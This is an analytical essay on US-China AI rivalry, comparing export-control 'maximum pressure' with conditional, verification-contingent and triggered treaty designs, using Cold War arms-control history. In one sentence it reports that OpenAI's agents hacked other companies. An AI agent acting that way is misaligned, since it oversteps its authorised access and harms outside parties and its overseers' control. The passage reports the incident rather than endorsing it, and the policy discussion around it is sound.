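Washington would also have to keep up the pressure, and its record is mixed. Feith told the Senate that the administration was on course to add fewer names to its export blacklist in 2026 than in any year for a decade. Japanese and Dutch companies were still selling China chipmaking equipment. The administration had shelved its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after Beijing threatened to retaliate, so in that case China successfully pressured the United States. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review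 of the forecasts in *Situational Awareness*, Dubach finds commercial deals and looser export controls where Aschenbrenner had expected a security response. The restrictions of November 2026 on remote access to chips closed one important gap, but they would have to survive the next round of trade talks.

Critics often object that export controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing such controls, so selling it chips would not stop it from seeking independence. He is probably right about Beijing's intentions, but his examples also show how good China is at catching up. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years. He thought this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to come by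 2030 at the latest. On his timetable, controls could give the United States an advantage when it matters most. If AI develops more slowly, Washington might have to negotiate after the advantage has faded.

### How a country that is falling behind might respond

The second and third steps assume that fear makes Beijing more willing to accept limits. International relations scholars describe a different possibility, the security dilemma. When one country tries to make itself safer, its rivals often can't tell whether it is preparing to defend itself or to attack. They respond with measures of their own, and both sides may end up less safe, even if neither wanted a conflict.

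Amodei describes export controls as a way to gain a buffer for careful work. Chinese officials see them as an attempt to hold their country back, and the hawks' own writing gives them grounds for this view. Amodei writes openly of containing regimes that stay outside his coalition, and Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces without suffering significant casualties. A Chinese planner who believed that would have to treat a growing American lead as a threat to China's survival.

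*Against Aschenbrenner* goes further, arguing that his essay helps create the race it claims to describe, because treating AI as a matter of national defence makes extreme measures seem reasonable. Current Affairs, an American magazine, accuses Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. Both criticisms have some force, but American hawks did not create China's ambitions. As Anthropic points out, Beijing launched its main programmes to build a domestic chip industry years before the export controls.

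A government in Beijing's position could respond in at least three ways.

China could respond to an American lead by speeding up its AI development. This is the most likely response while China still thinks it can catch up, as McGuire's own account implies. Aschenbrenner expected China to build data centres faster than the United States and steal the methods it lacked. He also warned that China might take less care than American companies in order to overtake them.

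China could respond to an American lead with sabotage. Aschenbrenner foresaw a limited period before the leader's advantage became permanent, during which others would have a strong incentive to disable its data centres. He gave the danger of a last-ditch attack as one reason to offer China a deal. Taiwan adds to the risk, because a war there could cut off the world's supply of advanced processors, and the fewer of those chips China can buy, the less it would lose from such a war.

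China could also bargain, if it had given up hope of catching up and thought a deal would leave it safer than an attack would. But Chinese leaders would not lose hope all at once. For a time, they might believe that they were losing but could still do something about it, and speeding up or sabotage would look most attractive then. McGuire's essay doesn't discuss sabotage.

Events in 2026 slightly support McGuire's view that fear helps. According to Anthropic, after it announced Mythos, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a fully automatic Gatling gun. Within months Beijing had agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. But Chinese companies also kept copying American models on a huge scale, so China was speeding up while it talked. And an incident channel is a much smaller concession than the limits McGuire has in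 mind.

### Whether the leader would still accept limits

McGuire says Beijing would negotiate to obtain "even modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". The United States would therefore have to slow down, at least a little, when its advantage was greatest. Companies and generals would argue that it had no reason to give up any of a two-year lead, especially to a country that McGuire says would have little leverage. Goldstein and Salib, who oppose racing between equals, accept that a country well ahead should race harder.

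A safety-concerned hawk can answer that AI remains dangerous even when China falls behind. An American president who feared losing control of the technology would want limits anyway, and could adopt them without losing the lead. But that president could slow American development without a treaty, and would need China's agreement only once China had nearly caught up again.

Beijing would also have to trust American promises. A country that expects to become much stronger can't easily convince a weaker one that it will keep its word once nobody can force it to, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Aschenbrenner's guarantee of noninterference has this problem, because China would be giving up its AI programme in return for a promise from a country with overwhelming power and a history of leaving agreements. The promise would be more believable if both sides accepted limits before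 the American lead became decisive, but the plan doesn't allow for limits that early.

McGuire's version gives Beijing less to gain than Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's, which offer it a share of AI's benefits. Sanctions work best as leverage when the target can end them by changing its behaviour, but McGuire wants export controls kept out of the dialogue, so China could not earn any relief by accepting limits.

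### Whether China would comply

The fourth step could solve the problem of verification, which worries both camps. McGuire thinks nobody can verify an agreement now, but very capable American models might change that. They could search satellite images and intercepted messages for signs of a hidden project, or break into Chinese networks. Even a modest chance of timely discovery might deter cheating. Nobody has tested this, though, and a secret laboratory could keep its computers off outside networks.

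Models that could break into a Chinese laboratory to look for violations could also sabotage it, or attack military systems. That might make Beijing want a hidden project even more, as protection against the country inspecting it.

If Washington has already closed every loophole in its export controls, it also has few economic penalties left for a country that breaks the agreement. It could turn to cyberattacks or military strikes, but these would be dangerous to carry out, so the threat would be less convincing.

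### Spending the lead on safety

Hawks want the lead to give American companies time for safety work and American diplomats leverage. In the interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead might spend six months making its own systems safe. It would then still be 18 months ahead, the lower end of McGuire's target. A country only 12 months ahead, the lower end of Anthropic's range, would have a six-month lead after the same work, less than the United States has now.

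The two uses also conflict because McGuire wants Beijing to see a rapidly expanding gap, but the gap grows more slowly, or shrinks, while American companies hold back to work on safety. Negotiations can outlast a short lead, too. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on a nuclear test ban in 1958 and did not agree on a partial ban until 1963.

Amodei answers that one can stay ahead either by moving faster or by holding the rival back. Racing uses up the time that safety work needs, while export controls widen the gap without making American companies hurry. This is the best argument for putting controls before speed, and someone who wants them to slow down could accept it too. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the approach might be futile and that there were real trade-offs.

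A lead also improves safety only if companies use it to proceed more cautiously. Aschenbrenner assumed that a country two years ahead would be willing to stop for six months, but companies compete with each other as well as with China. Amodei replies that a law can bind all the American companies at once, while nothing similar exists between the two countries. So the plan depends on Congress or the president to make the companies use the lead for safety. A wider lead over China would remove one of the main arguments against such a law, but would not be enough to get it passed.

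### The Cuban Missile Crisis

McGuire's main historical evidence is his claim that nuclear talks achieved nothing substantive before October 1962, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. Within nine months, he says, the two countries had agreed on the partial test ban and a hotline between their capitals.

His account of the earlier years is slightly too bleak, since both countries signed the 1959 treaty that banned nuclear explosions and military bases in Antarctica. The crisis clearly made agreement easier, but it is less clear whether American superiority, which McGuire's plan relies on, also helped. The United States had been superior for 17 years by then. In 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb.

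In 1962 the United States still had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. Many historians think Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, sent missiles to Cuba partly to make up for that. If they are right, American superiority helped cause the crisis, because the weaker side looked for a quick but dangerous way to catch up.

Both sides also made concessions to end the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. The 1963 agreements bound both countries but did not limit the size of their arsenals. The Soviet Union then built many more missiles, and the two countries did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when their forces were much closer to equal.

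The crisis is therefore better evidence that shared fear leads rivals to negotiate than that superiority does. In 1962 both sides feared a war that would destroy them. Under maximum pressure, China would instead fear the United States, and might behave differently. The 2026 talks fit the 1962 pattern on a small scale, because they followed shared alarm over Mythos when the American lead had hardly changed.

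Hawks have a better precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In 1983 the United States began to place new missiles in Western Europe to counter Soviet ones. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks but later returned, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their missiles of this kind. Pressure and dialogue seem to have worked together, though Mikhail Gorbachev had also become Soviet leader by then. However, the United States had offered since 1981 to cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union gave up its own, whereas McGuire would refuse to discuss the export controls.

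A weaker country can also accept a lower limit for a while. In 1922 Japan agreed to keep only three-fifths as much battleship tonnage as the United States, which could have outbuilt it. Japan resented the ratio and announced in 1934 that it would withdraw. Aschenbrenner cites this treaty as a case in which disarmament made a rivalry less stable. The treaty also suggests that terms won by a stronger country may last only until the weaker one recovers.

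### Tegmark's alternative and the question of goodwill

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei's coalition plan in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He calls the race to AGI a suicide race, in which both countries lose whoever finishes first, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He also argues that if the West scales up quickly, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety.

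Corr reports that in 2023 Amodei put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10 to 25%. But Amodei thinks careful companies with a lead can probably keep control, which Tegmark considers highly unlikely if they go on scaling rapidly. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* suggested that people like Amodei may also think permanent authoritarian rule is more likely than loss of control, while most people who worry about AI safety think the reverse. Someone who holds the first view can accept much of what Tegmark says about the race and still want to win it.

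Tegmark's alternative is to develop only what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable systems for particular purposes, such as designing medicines or driving cars. Each country would set its own safety standards, as it does for drugs and aircraft. A company could not build or release AGI until it had shown, with numbers, that the risk was low enough. The United States and China would adopt such rules separately, out of self-interest, then harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

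McGuire's warning about goodwill doesn't quite fit this plan. Tegmark expects China to restrain its companies for the same reason it keeps unsafe drugs off the market, and his proposal doesn't require Washington to sell China chips. But it does require Beijing to share his view of the danger. If Chinese leaders decided that they could control AGI, or that the benefits were worth the risk, American companies would hold back while Chinese ones went ahead. Hawks can fairly say that the United States should not stake its security on what Chinese leaders believe.

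Maximum pressure has the same weakness. If Chinese leaders concluded that the United States was about to gain permanent dominance, the plan would work only if they thought it better to rely on American promises than to attack the data centres or make a last attempt to catch up.

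## Conditional and verification-contingent proposals

Maximum pressure and Tegmark's plan both depend on how Chinese leaders see the danger of AI. Many cooperation advocates now try to reduce that dependence by attaching conditions to restraint. Depending on the proposal, the United States would slow down only if China did too, only once inspectors could verify compliance, or only if AI passed an agreed level of danger.

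Earlier proposals were blunter. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development. It capped training runs at 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of the main limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's later draft.

### Four kinds of condition

The newer proposals use four designs, separately or in combination:

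- **Matching commitments:** Each side keeps a limit only while the other side keeps the same one.
- **Verification-contingent limits:** The two sides agree on limits now, but the limits take effect only once each side can check the other's compliance.
- **Triggered limits:** Nothing changes until a stated danger appears, such as a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon.
- **Phased limits that lapse on breach:** The limits start small and tighten in steps. If one side breaks them, the other side's obligations end.

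Suppose the limit is a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Under a matching commitment, American companies would observe the ban from the first day and stop observing it if China did. A verification-contingent ban would begin once inspectors could account for all large clusters, and a triggered ban would begin once some model failed an agreed safety test. A phased ban might first cover runs above 10²⁷ operations, then lower the threshold to 10²⁶ a year later if both sides had complied.

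Conditional commitments are promises to accept a limit only if the other side does the same (matching commitments) or a stated event occurs (triggered limits). Conditions can also weaken restraint. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. If other companies adopted such a rule, one company's release without protections would allow the rest to relax their requirements too.

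### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked other companies, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 signatures. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence.

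The letter's signatories asked the American government to back international work on tools and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the industry (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The blogger thezvi strongly endorses the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and describes it as preparation for future coordination.

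They turned to the government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to a prisoner's dilemma. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading supporter of rapid development, said after the July incident that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

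The letter's signatories asked for the tools that a verification-contingent agreement would need, but they did not propose a limit that would begin when the tools were ready. A hawk could therefore sign the letter without giving up any of the American lead. The tools would also have to monitor automated research, which is hard to see from outside.

### The Institute for Progress and "if-then" pacing

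IFP's August report responds to the letter and tries to define pacing more precisely. It proposes an "if-then" rule in which experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Under this rule, AI could still improve much faster than it does now.

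IFP gives several illustrations of possible thresholds but doesn't endorse any of them:

- Models improve on difficult tests faster than a set rate.
- An AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.
- An AI system designs an effective biological weapon that someone could make cheaply with equipment on sale to the public.
- A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, causes more than a set amount of harm.

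Two of IFP's 23 recommendations concern diplomacy. Recommendation 22 is that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to develop common guidelines for managing the risks of automated research, and to begin discussing which verification technologies the two countries might use and whether they or a third party should do the checking. IFP points out that companies from both countries signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

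Recommendation 23 is that countries with national AI institutes work together on the same guidelines and build their technical ability to verify. American and Chinese companies use large numbers of chips in third countries, so an arrangement that covered only American and Chinese territory would miss those chips.

Neither recommendation would limit anyone's AI development. IFP wants governments to have the option of limits later, and in the meantime it would extend the American lead through tighter export controls and better security. Its plan is close to McGuire's, but IFP would start preparing an agreement now, while McGuire would wait for a wider lead before any serious negotiation. At home, IFP would have a government agency and the AI industry jointly build verification tools, including a data centre whose work outsiders could fully check.

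IFP recognises that guidelines alone give each country a reason to claim more caution than it practises, since each would gain if only the other managed its risks. It also warns that foreign governments may trust verification tools less if the American government helped to make them. It says several governments would ideally take part in the work or at least be able to see it.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

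The fullest plan for triggered limits comes from Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. They reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and combined the parts they found most promising into a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would work as follows:

1. National AI safety institutes set a compute threshold and revise it as algorithms improve.
2. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold submits it to audits during development. Public auditors examine the model's inner workings, while accredited private firms can check the developer's security and management.
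3. If the institutes conclude that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the government responsible for the developer makes sure that work on it pauses.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues say it could be effective only if the United States and China joined. Governments would check compliance through records of chip sales, measurements of power use, and inspections, some at short notice. Scholefield and colleagues do not set a threshold, but the thresholds in the proposals they reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

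The treaty would work only if tests could show when a model had become too dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that testing is an immature science and that Britain's AI Security Institute does not consider its own tests good enough to certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that can't answer hard questions about viruses probably can't help anyone make one, but a model that can answer them may still be of little use to an amateur in a laboratory. A government that wanted to continue could therefore accept the test result but deny that it showed any danger.

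One remedy is to put the burden of proof on developers. Under the treaty, the institutes could demand a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below a stated level. Regulators in other high-risk industries do the same. A government that distrusted its rival would still have to decide whether to believe the safety case.

Deciding who would run the tests is harder. The most revealing audits require access to a model's inner workings, which institutes may be able to get only for models developed by companies in their own country. The institutes would then have to accept each other's results, so a Chinese institution would in effect decide whether a Chinese model was dangerous enough to pause. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections, but governments would still be responsible for enforcing a pause, and the provisions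 they list include no penalty for a government that refuses. They describe another proposal in which members would restrict trade in AI products with countries that failed to meet the standards, and a similar measure could fill this gap.

### A jointly backed laboratory

Goldstein and Salib think most agreements to hold AI back would require countries to give up too much. A country that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth, whereas one that gives up nuclear missiles can spend the savings on houses and hospitals. Goldstein and Salib therefore call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" and look for a way to end the race without giving up the technology.

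Software is easy to copy, so the leading country could let its rival catch up at any time by handing over its best model. But a promise to share would not be credible, because either side could develop a better model in secret and share an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib instead propose a laboratory that both governments support and that stays ahead of all others. They suggest merging two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and giving the merged company more chips than any competitor. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values.

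The two countries would also share the chips that run the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country that can't run many copies of it. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%. If they split their combined capacity evenly, China's share would triple. Goldstein and Salib propose sharing only the chips that run models, but even that would require Washington to abandon the purpose of its export controls.

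The joint laboratory is a kind of matching commitment, because each government would stop racing only while the laboratory remained the best in the world. They would still have to check that no secret project had overtaken it.

The condition also limits how cautious the laboratory could be. Goldstein and Salib expect the laboratory to take more care than two racing countries would, but it would lose its purpose if it fell behind. If it spent a year on safety while private companies kept going, one of them might pass it. To prevent that, the governments would have to slow those companies down too, which would require much of the agreement the laboratory was meant to replace.

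### Amodei's partial convergence

Amodei has moved towards the advocates without giving up the hawks' main claims. In his September essay, he explains that he saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

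1. AI companies give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the companies follow their own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

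The Indian Express reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for anyone else. The agreement among companies would be a matching commitment, in which each would slow down on the understanding that the others did too.

He attaches much stricter conditions to cooperation with China. Shultz quotes him as saying that a slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian countries. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he thinks any agreement with Beijing would need either strong verification or a scope narrow enough that a breach gave neither side an existential military advantage. The second option is unusual because it doesn't require inspectors to catch every violation. For example, if China secretly broke a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the danger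 to everyone would increase, but China would not gain control of the world.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement in Amodei's essay: a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, common tests for the most serious risks, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a full pause. Amodei expects a full pause to be out of reach because it would be hard to verify. He also thinks that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would make limits easier to negotiate later, so, like the hawks, he would build the lead before negotiating all but the narrowest agreements.

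He told readers in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile repost of the news. If a slowdown can't safely last longer than that lead, the United States can't take the extra year or two he wants unless it widens the lead or China slows down too.

Amodei's November essay proposes five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If each model helped build the next, this would allow at most four to six new models a year. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic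 already waits 14 days before using its new frontier models this way, except for safety work, and has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

The New Indian Express objects that no one can measure a speed limit on self-improvement. Satellites could count the missiles limited by the American-Soviet arms treaties, but a data centre where a model is training its successor looks much like one where a model is answering users' questions. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a similar argument about pacing in general, that nobody can measure the frontier. A waiting period avoids part of the problem, because an evaluator inside a company only has to check whether a particular model has been doing research before the period ended, not measure progress.

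The same check in China would require foreign evaluators in Chinese companies and Chinese evaluators in American ones, which amounts to whole-lab inspection. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that American companies have let friendly evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee can see, because they want to protect their intellectual property. The companies would presumably show Chinese inspectors less.

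thezvi also asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would want a pause if every relevant country joined it. A verified agreement with China would remove one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause, that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and no concession by Beijing would change those. thezvi suspects that Amodei would oppose even a universal pause. Conditional proposals can win over hawks whose only objection is China, but not those who would reject the limit anyway.

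### The designs against the four objections

The table compares the designs by the objections they weaken, the objections that remain, and who would decide whether the condition had been met.

| Design | Objections it weakens | What remains | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching commitments | Defection, if it is open, because the other side can resume at once. Catching up, because neither side has to slow down alone | Verification and track record: a hidden breach has no consequences until someone finds it | Each government, for itself |
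| Verification-contingent limits | Verification, because no limit applies before the checks work. Track record, because less depends on trust | Catching up while engineers build the tools. Defection through projects too small to detect | Experts from both sides, if they can agree on a standard |
| Triggered limits | Catching up, but only until the trigger | Defection, verification and track record, all of which return once the limit begins | Testing institutes, each probably judging its own country's models |
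| Phased limits that lapse on breach | Defection, because early cheating gains little. Track record, because each phase provides new evidence | Verification in every phase. Catching up if a breach stays hidden | Each government, or a rule that both accept in advance |

Combining these designs would address more of the objections than any single design. Limits that took effect only once they could be verified, started small, and lapsed if breached would weaken the objections about defection, verification and track record. But China could still catch up while engineers built the verification tools, and the combined limits would take longer than any single design to have much effect.

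Compliance in the early phases is weaker evidence of later compliance than it looks. A government that planned to cheat would have good reason to comply while the limits were loose, then break them once its rival had slowed down substantially. China's record has the same weakness, since most of the promises it kept under inspection were easy to keep.

Matching commitments help only if each side would prefer a joint slowdown to winning. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that separates two situations. In the first, called Trust, both countries want to pause but each fears the other will continue. In the second, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the country behind speeds up to overtake it. A matching offer could solve the first problem but not the second, because the country behind would not match the pause.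 In the model, Subversion ends when that country comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. That result counts against relying on export controls alone, although a model with four parameters can't show what Beijing would do.

### A suspected breach after six months

None of the main proposals details how phased limits would lapse. A hypothetical case shows why this matters. In January 2027, the United States and China agree to run AI development at half speed for six months, then at quarter speed. The United States starts eight months ahead, measured in progress at the old speed. At the end of June, American satellites find an undeclared building in China with enough cooling for 30,000 H100-equivalents. Beijing says a company uses it to run chatbots and forgot to register it.

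Suppose Washington had put the chance of Chinese cheating at one in five, and such a building is three times as likely to turn up if China is cheating as if it isn't. Finding one raises the chance of cheating to 43%, leaving a 57% chance that China is complying. In the earlier example of the payoffs from racing, a country with no means of detection should show restraint if the chance that its rival complies is at least 1/(pL), where pL is the expected loss from a catastrophe. If pL is 2, the threshold is 50%, so the United States should stay in the agreement, but only narrowly. If pL is 1.5, the threshold is 67%, so it should leave. Two officials who agree about the photographs could therefore give the president opposite advice because they estimate the expected loss differently.

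Washington could also ask to inspect the building and wait two months for an answer before moving to the tighter limits. The table shows what Washington would lose by waiting at the existing half speed.

| What China has been doing | American lead after six months | Lead after two more months |
|---|---|---|
| Complying, at half speed | 8 months | 8 months |
| Cheating, at three-quarters speed | 6.5 months | 6 months |
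| Cheating, at full speed | 5 months | 4 months |

At ordinary rates of progress, waiting makes sense because it shortens the United States' lead by at most one month, while leaving over a false alarm would destroy a working agreement. Waiting would not make sense if the hidden site was automating research and let China advance at five times the old speed. China would then make ten months of progress during the two-month wait and finish four months ahead. A site of that size probably couldn't do this today, but hawks are worried about the time when it could.

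The agreement could make the decision easier by changing what Washington has to prove. If the limits lapse when a government fails to open a suspected site within 30 days, Washington needs to show only that its inspectors asked for access and did not get it. Requiring proof of a breach instead could leave the two governments arguing for years about whether one occurred.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a rule of this kind. If a party complained of serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote, but none could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But China and Russia refused to recognise them, disputing that the rule had been used properly.

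Such a rule would reverse the default in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, in which either country can block an inspection. It would also be easier to abuse, because an American government that wanted to end the slowdown could demand to inspect a missile base, knowing that Beijing would refuse. The agreement could limit the number of requests, or let a refusal cancel only the next tightening rather than the whole slowdown.

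Under a simple matching commitment, the United States could return to full speed the day it saw the photographs. If the building did run chatbots, China would see an unprovoked American breach and return to full speed too. Triggered limits don't cover this case unless the agreement also specifies what happens after cheating, because a suspicious building isn't the danger that triggered them.

### The hawks' rejoinders

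A country can race again once a limit lapses, but it can't recover the time it lost. In the example, American companies would have made four months of progress in eight. Hawks can add that governments may hesitate to invoke a breach. A president whose summit depended on the agreement, or who needed rare earths, would have reasons to accept the story about chatbots.

Triggers also pose a problem for the leading country. An American company would probably be the first to build a model that crossed a danger threshold. If the limit applied only to models above the threshold, Chinese companies could keep advancing for about eight months until they reached it too, and the American lead would be gone. If the limit instead stopped both countries as soon as the first model crossed the threshold, China would have to stop at a lower level than the United States had reached, and Salib expects it to refuse.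 IFP says that any policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious countries, but it doesn't explain how a threshold could be equally fair to the leader and the follower.

Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* makes a more sweeping argument against the employees' letter: an agreement to pace AI would be unverifiable, so it would slow down only the United States. It compares this to the Paris climate agreement, under which the United States promised prompt cuts in emissions while China promised only to stop increasing them by about 2030. Dossier sees AI mainly as a productivity tool and doubts the danger, so it does not speak for safety-concerned hawks, but McGuire says much the same about verification. Their objection is strong against slowing down now but weaker against the letter, whose signatories wanted to develop the tools that Dossier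 says are missing.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security company Gladstone AI, take AI risk seriously but do not expect a treaty. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers instead expect Trump and Xi to strike a deal after an AI accident that kills many people. Jeremie says the United States does not yet have the technology to be confident that China had stopped, and the brothers want it to prepare its enforcement tools beforehand.

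Their proposal amounts to an unwritten limit that an emergency would trigger. An advocate could reply that two frightened presidents would negotiate better if their officials had already agreed on what counts as an emergency and what each side would do in one. A deal between leaders would not need Senate approval, but the next president could abandon it more easily than a treaty, which is one of Beijing's complaints about American promises.

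### Conditions as an excuse for delay

Conditions can also make it easy to do nothing. A government that doesn't want to slow down can say it would gladly do so once verification works, and then find fault with every method. No technology will ever rule out all hidden projects, so the condition might never be met.

Nuclear diplomacy gives some reason for this worry. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to a ban on all nuclear tests, but the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets would allow only three. They settled for a ban that left out underground tests, and both countries went on testing underground for decades. The Americans may have been right that three inspections were too few, but the dispute over the standard of proof deprived both countries of most of the restraint the ban was supposed to bring.

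There may be less time to argue over AI. Secure chips with built-in monitoring are probably years away, and Rodriguez reports that one of Anthropic's founders thinks AI could be improving itself without human help in 2027. If governments waited for the best technology, an agreement might start after the danger it was meant to prevent.

The Korea Times therefore recommends the reverse order, calling a slowdown a "precondition" that would allow time to build verification, independent testing and a system for monitoring incidents. Companies would make voluntary pledges first, and governments would add binding rules later. This solves the timing problem, but nobody could check the slowdown when it began, which is what hawks most object to.

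Some of the delay is avoidable. Human inspectors could start work in known laboratories without new technology, and the two governments could set a date by which each must accept a specified method or explain publicly why not. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could probably slow down alone and keep its lead. If that is right, American rules need not wait for China.

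Others reject the whole approach. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligent AI. Common Dreams reports that Casar repeated the call on the day Amodei published his second essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company that helps write the conditions could choose ones it already meets.

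### How the two governments responded

Both governments were hostile to Amodei's first essay, for different reasons. On 14 September President Trump described calls for his administration to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The same day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, and that all parties should work together.

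Trump was objecting to the slowdown and Guo to the attempt to hold China back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the broadcaster that Beijing would ask what cooperation would consist of if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to chips. Amodei's narrowest proposal, a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, is a good answer because it would protect China too and require it to give up little. His speed limit is not, because China would have to slow down while it was behind, and the export controls would stay in place however well it complied.

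Washington has been more willing to interfere with AI companies than Trump's language suggests. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own models after officials judged it had similar abilities. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed in September, encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. These measures hold back particular models or add supervision, and they apply regardless of what China does.

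By November Trump was talking of "joint guardrails" with Xi. The agenda Bessent set out for their officials that month included shared practices for managing the risks of new models, as does the first half of IFP's Recommendation 22. The second half of the recommendation is to prepare ways to verify an agreement, which was not among the three aims Bessent listed.
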